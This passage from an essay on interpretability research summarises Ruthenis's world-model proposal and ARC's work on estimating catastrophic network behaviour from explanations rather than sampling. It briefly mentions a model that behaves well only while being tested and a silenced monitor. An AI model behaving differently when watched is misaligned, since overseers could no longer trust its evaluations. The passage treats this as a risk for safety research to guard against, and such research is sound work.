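In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), Thane Ruthenis proposes deciphering a system's world model before its planner and heuristics, which reverses the usual priority. The world model is the system's internal knowledge of what exists and how things affect one another. Ruthenis argues that a general search is probably fairly simple, while heuristics can have messy internals that researchers can only interpret one at a time. But many parts of a system need to use the world model, so its concepts should have a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could read the whole world model at once.

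Another response to the long tail is to organise knowledge rather than shorten it. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved in 2006 that powerful prediction algorithms must have long descriptions, so no capable system's knowledge will fit on a page. But people can find what they need in Wikipedia without remembering all of it, because every article has a title and links.

Othello-GPT's regular, editable board representation supports this hope. Representations in language models look less regular. Ruthenis notes that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. He suspects that researchers have not yet recognised the unified world model, or that one forms only in more capable systems.

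If the method worked, developers could define a goal in terms of the system's own concepts and train the system towards it. They could also keep only the world model, and either train a new decision-making network on top of it or write a search by hand. This would partly avoid the problem of absence, because nobody would need to prove that the discarded planner and heuristics were harmless. Developers would still have to check that the world model contained no harmful rules.

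The handwritten search depends most on planning being compact. If good planning requires thousands of heuristics, such a search might be as slow as Leela's search program without its network's suggestions. Developers could train the new decision-making network instead, but it might learn its own bag of heuristics and be no easier to check than the old one.

### Explanations that nobody can read

In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), people don't need to understand the explanation, which could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. A program would use it to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic.

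Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Researchers could work out this probability from about 3 million samples, but would need around 10¹⁸ to observe the catastrophe directly. However, if one learned rule makes all three conditions true together, the probability could be as high as one in a million. The explanation therefore has to include how the rules interact, which the company with the silenced monitor needed to know.

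ARC also forbids its estimators to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs, a first analysis predicts an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC's estimator would return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until an explanation provided grounds for predicting the same output on other inputs. This precaution makes sense for a model that may behave well only when it is being tested.

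This approach therefore doesn't require searching for planners, because the estimate would cover harm from a planner, a false fact or a combination of habits. Even a compact planner might not have a short explanation. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. The rules take perhaps 200 bits, but explaining one regularity may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells.

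ARC hopes a program could build the explanation while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training does. The program may need access to the training process, because most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a finished program so thoroughly that nobody can work out how it does its job. So far, ARC has methods that beat sampling on some networks with random weights. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on the trained network with 432 parameters.

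Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every behaviour of a network has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

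ARC would lose less than the other programmes if planning were a bag of heuristics, because its explanations may be as long as the network. Its program would still have to track how all the rules interact, which could make the estimates require too much compute. A compact planner would make this tracking easier, but would not by itself let anyone give the planner a new goal. ARC wrote in an earlier essay that retargeting a search would require solving interpretability in a "qualitatively different sense".
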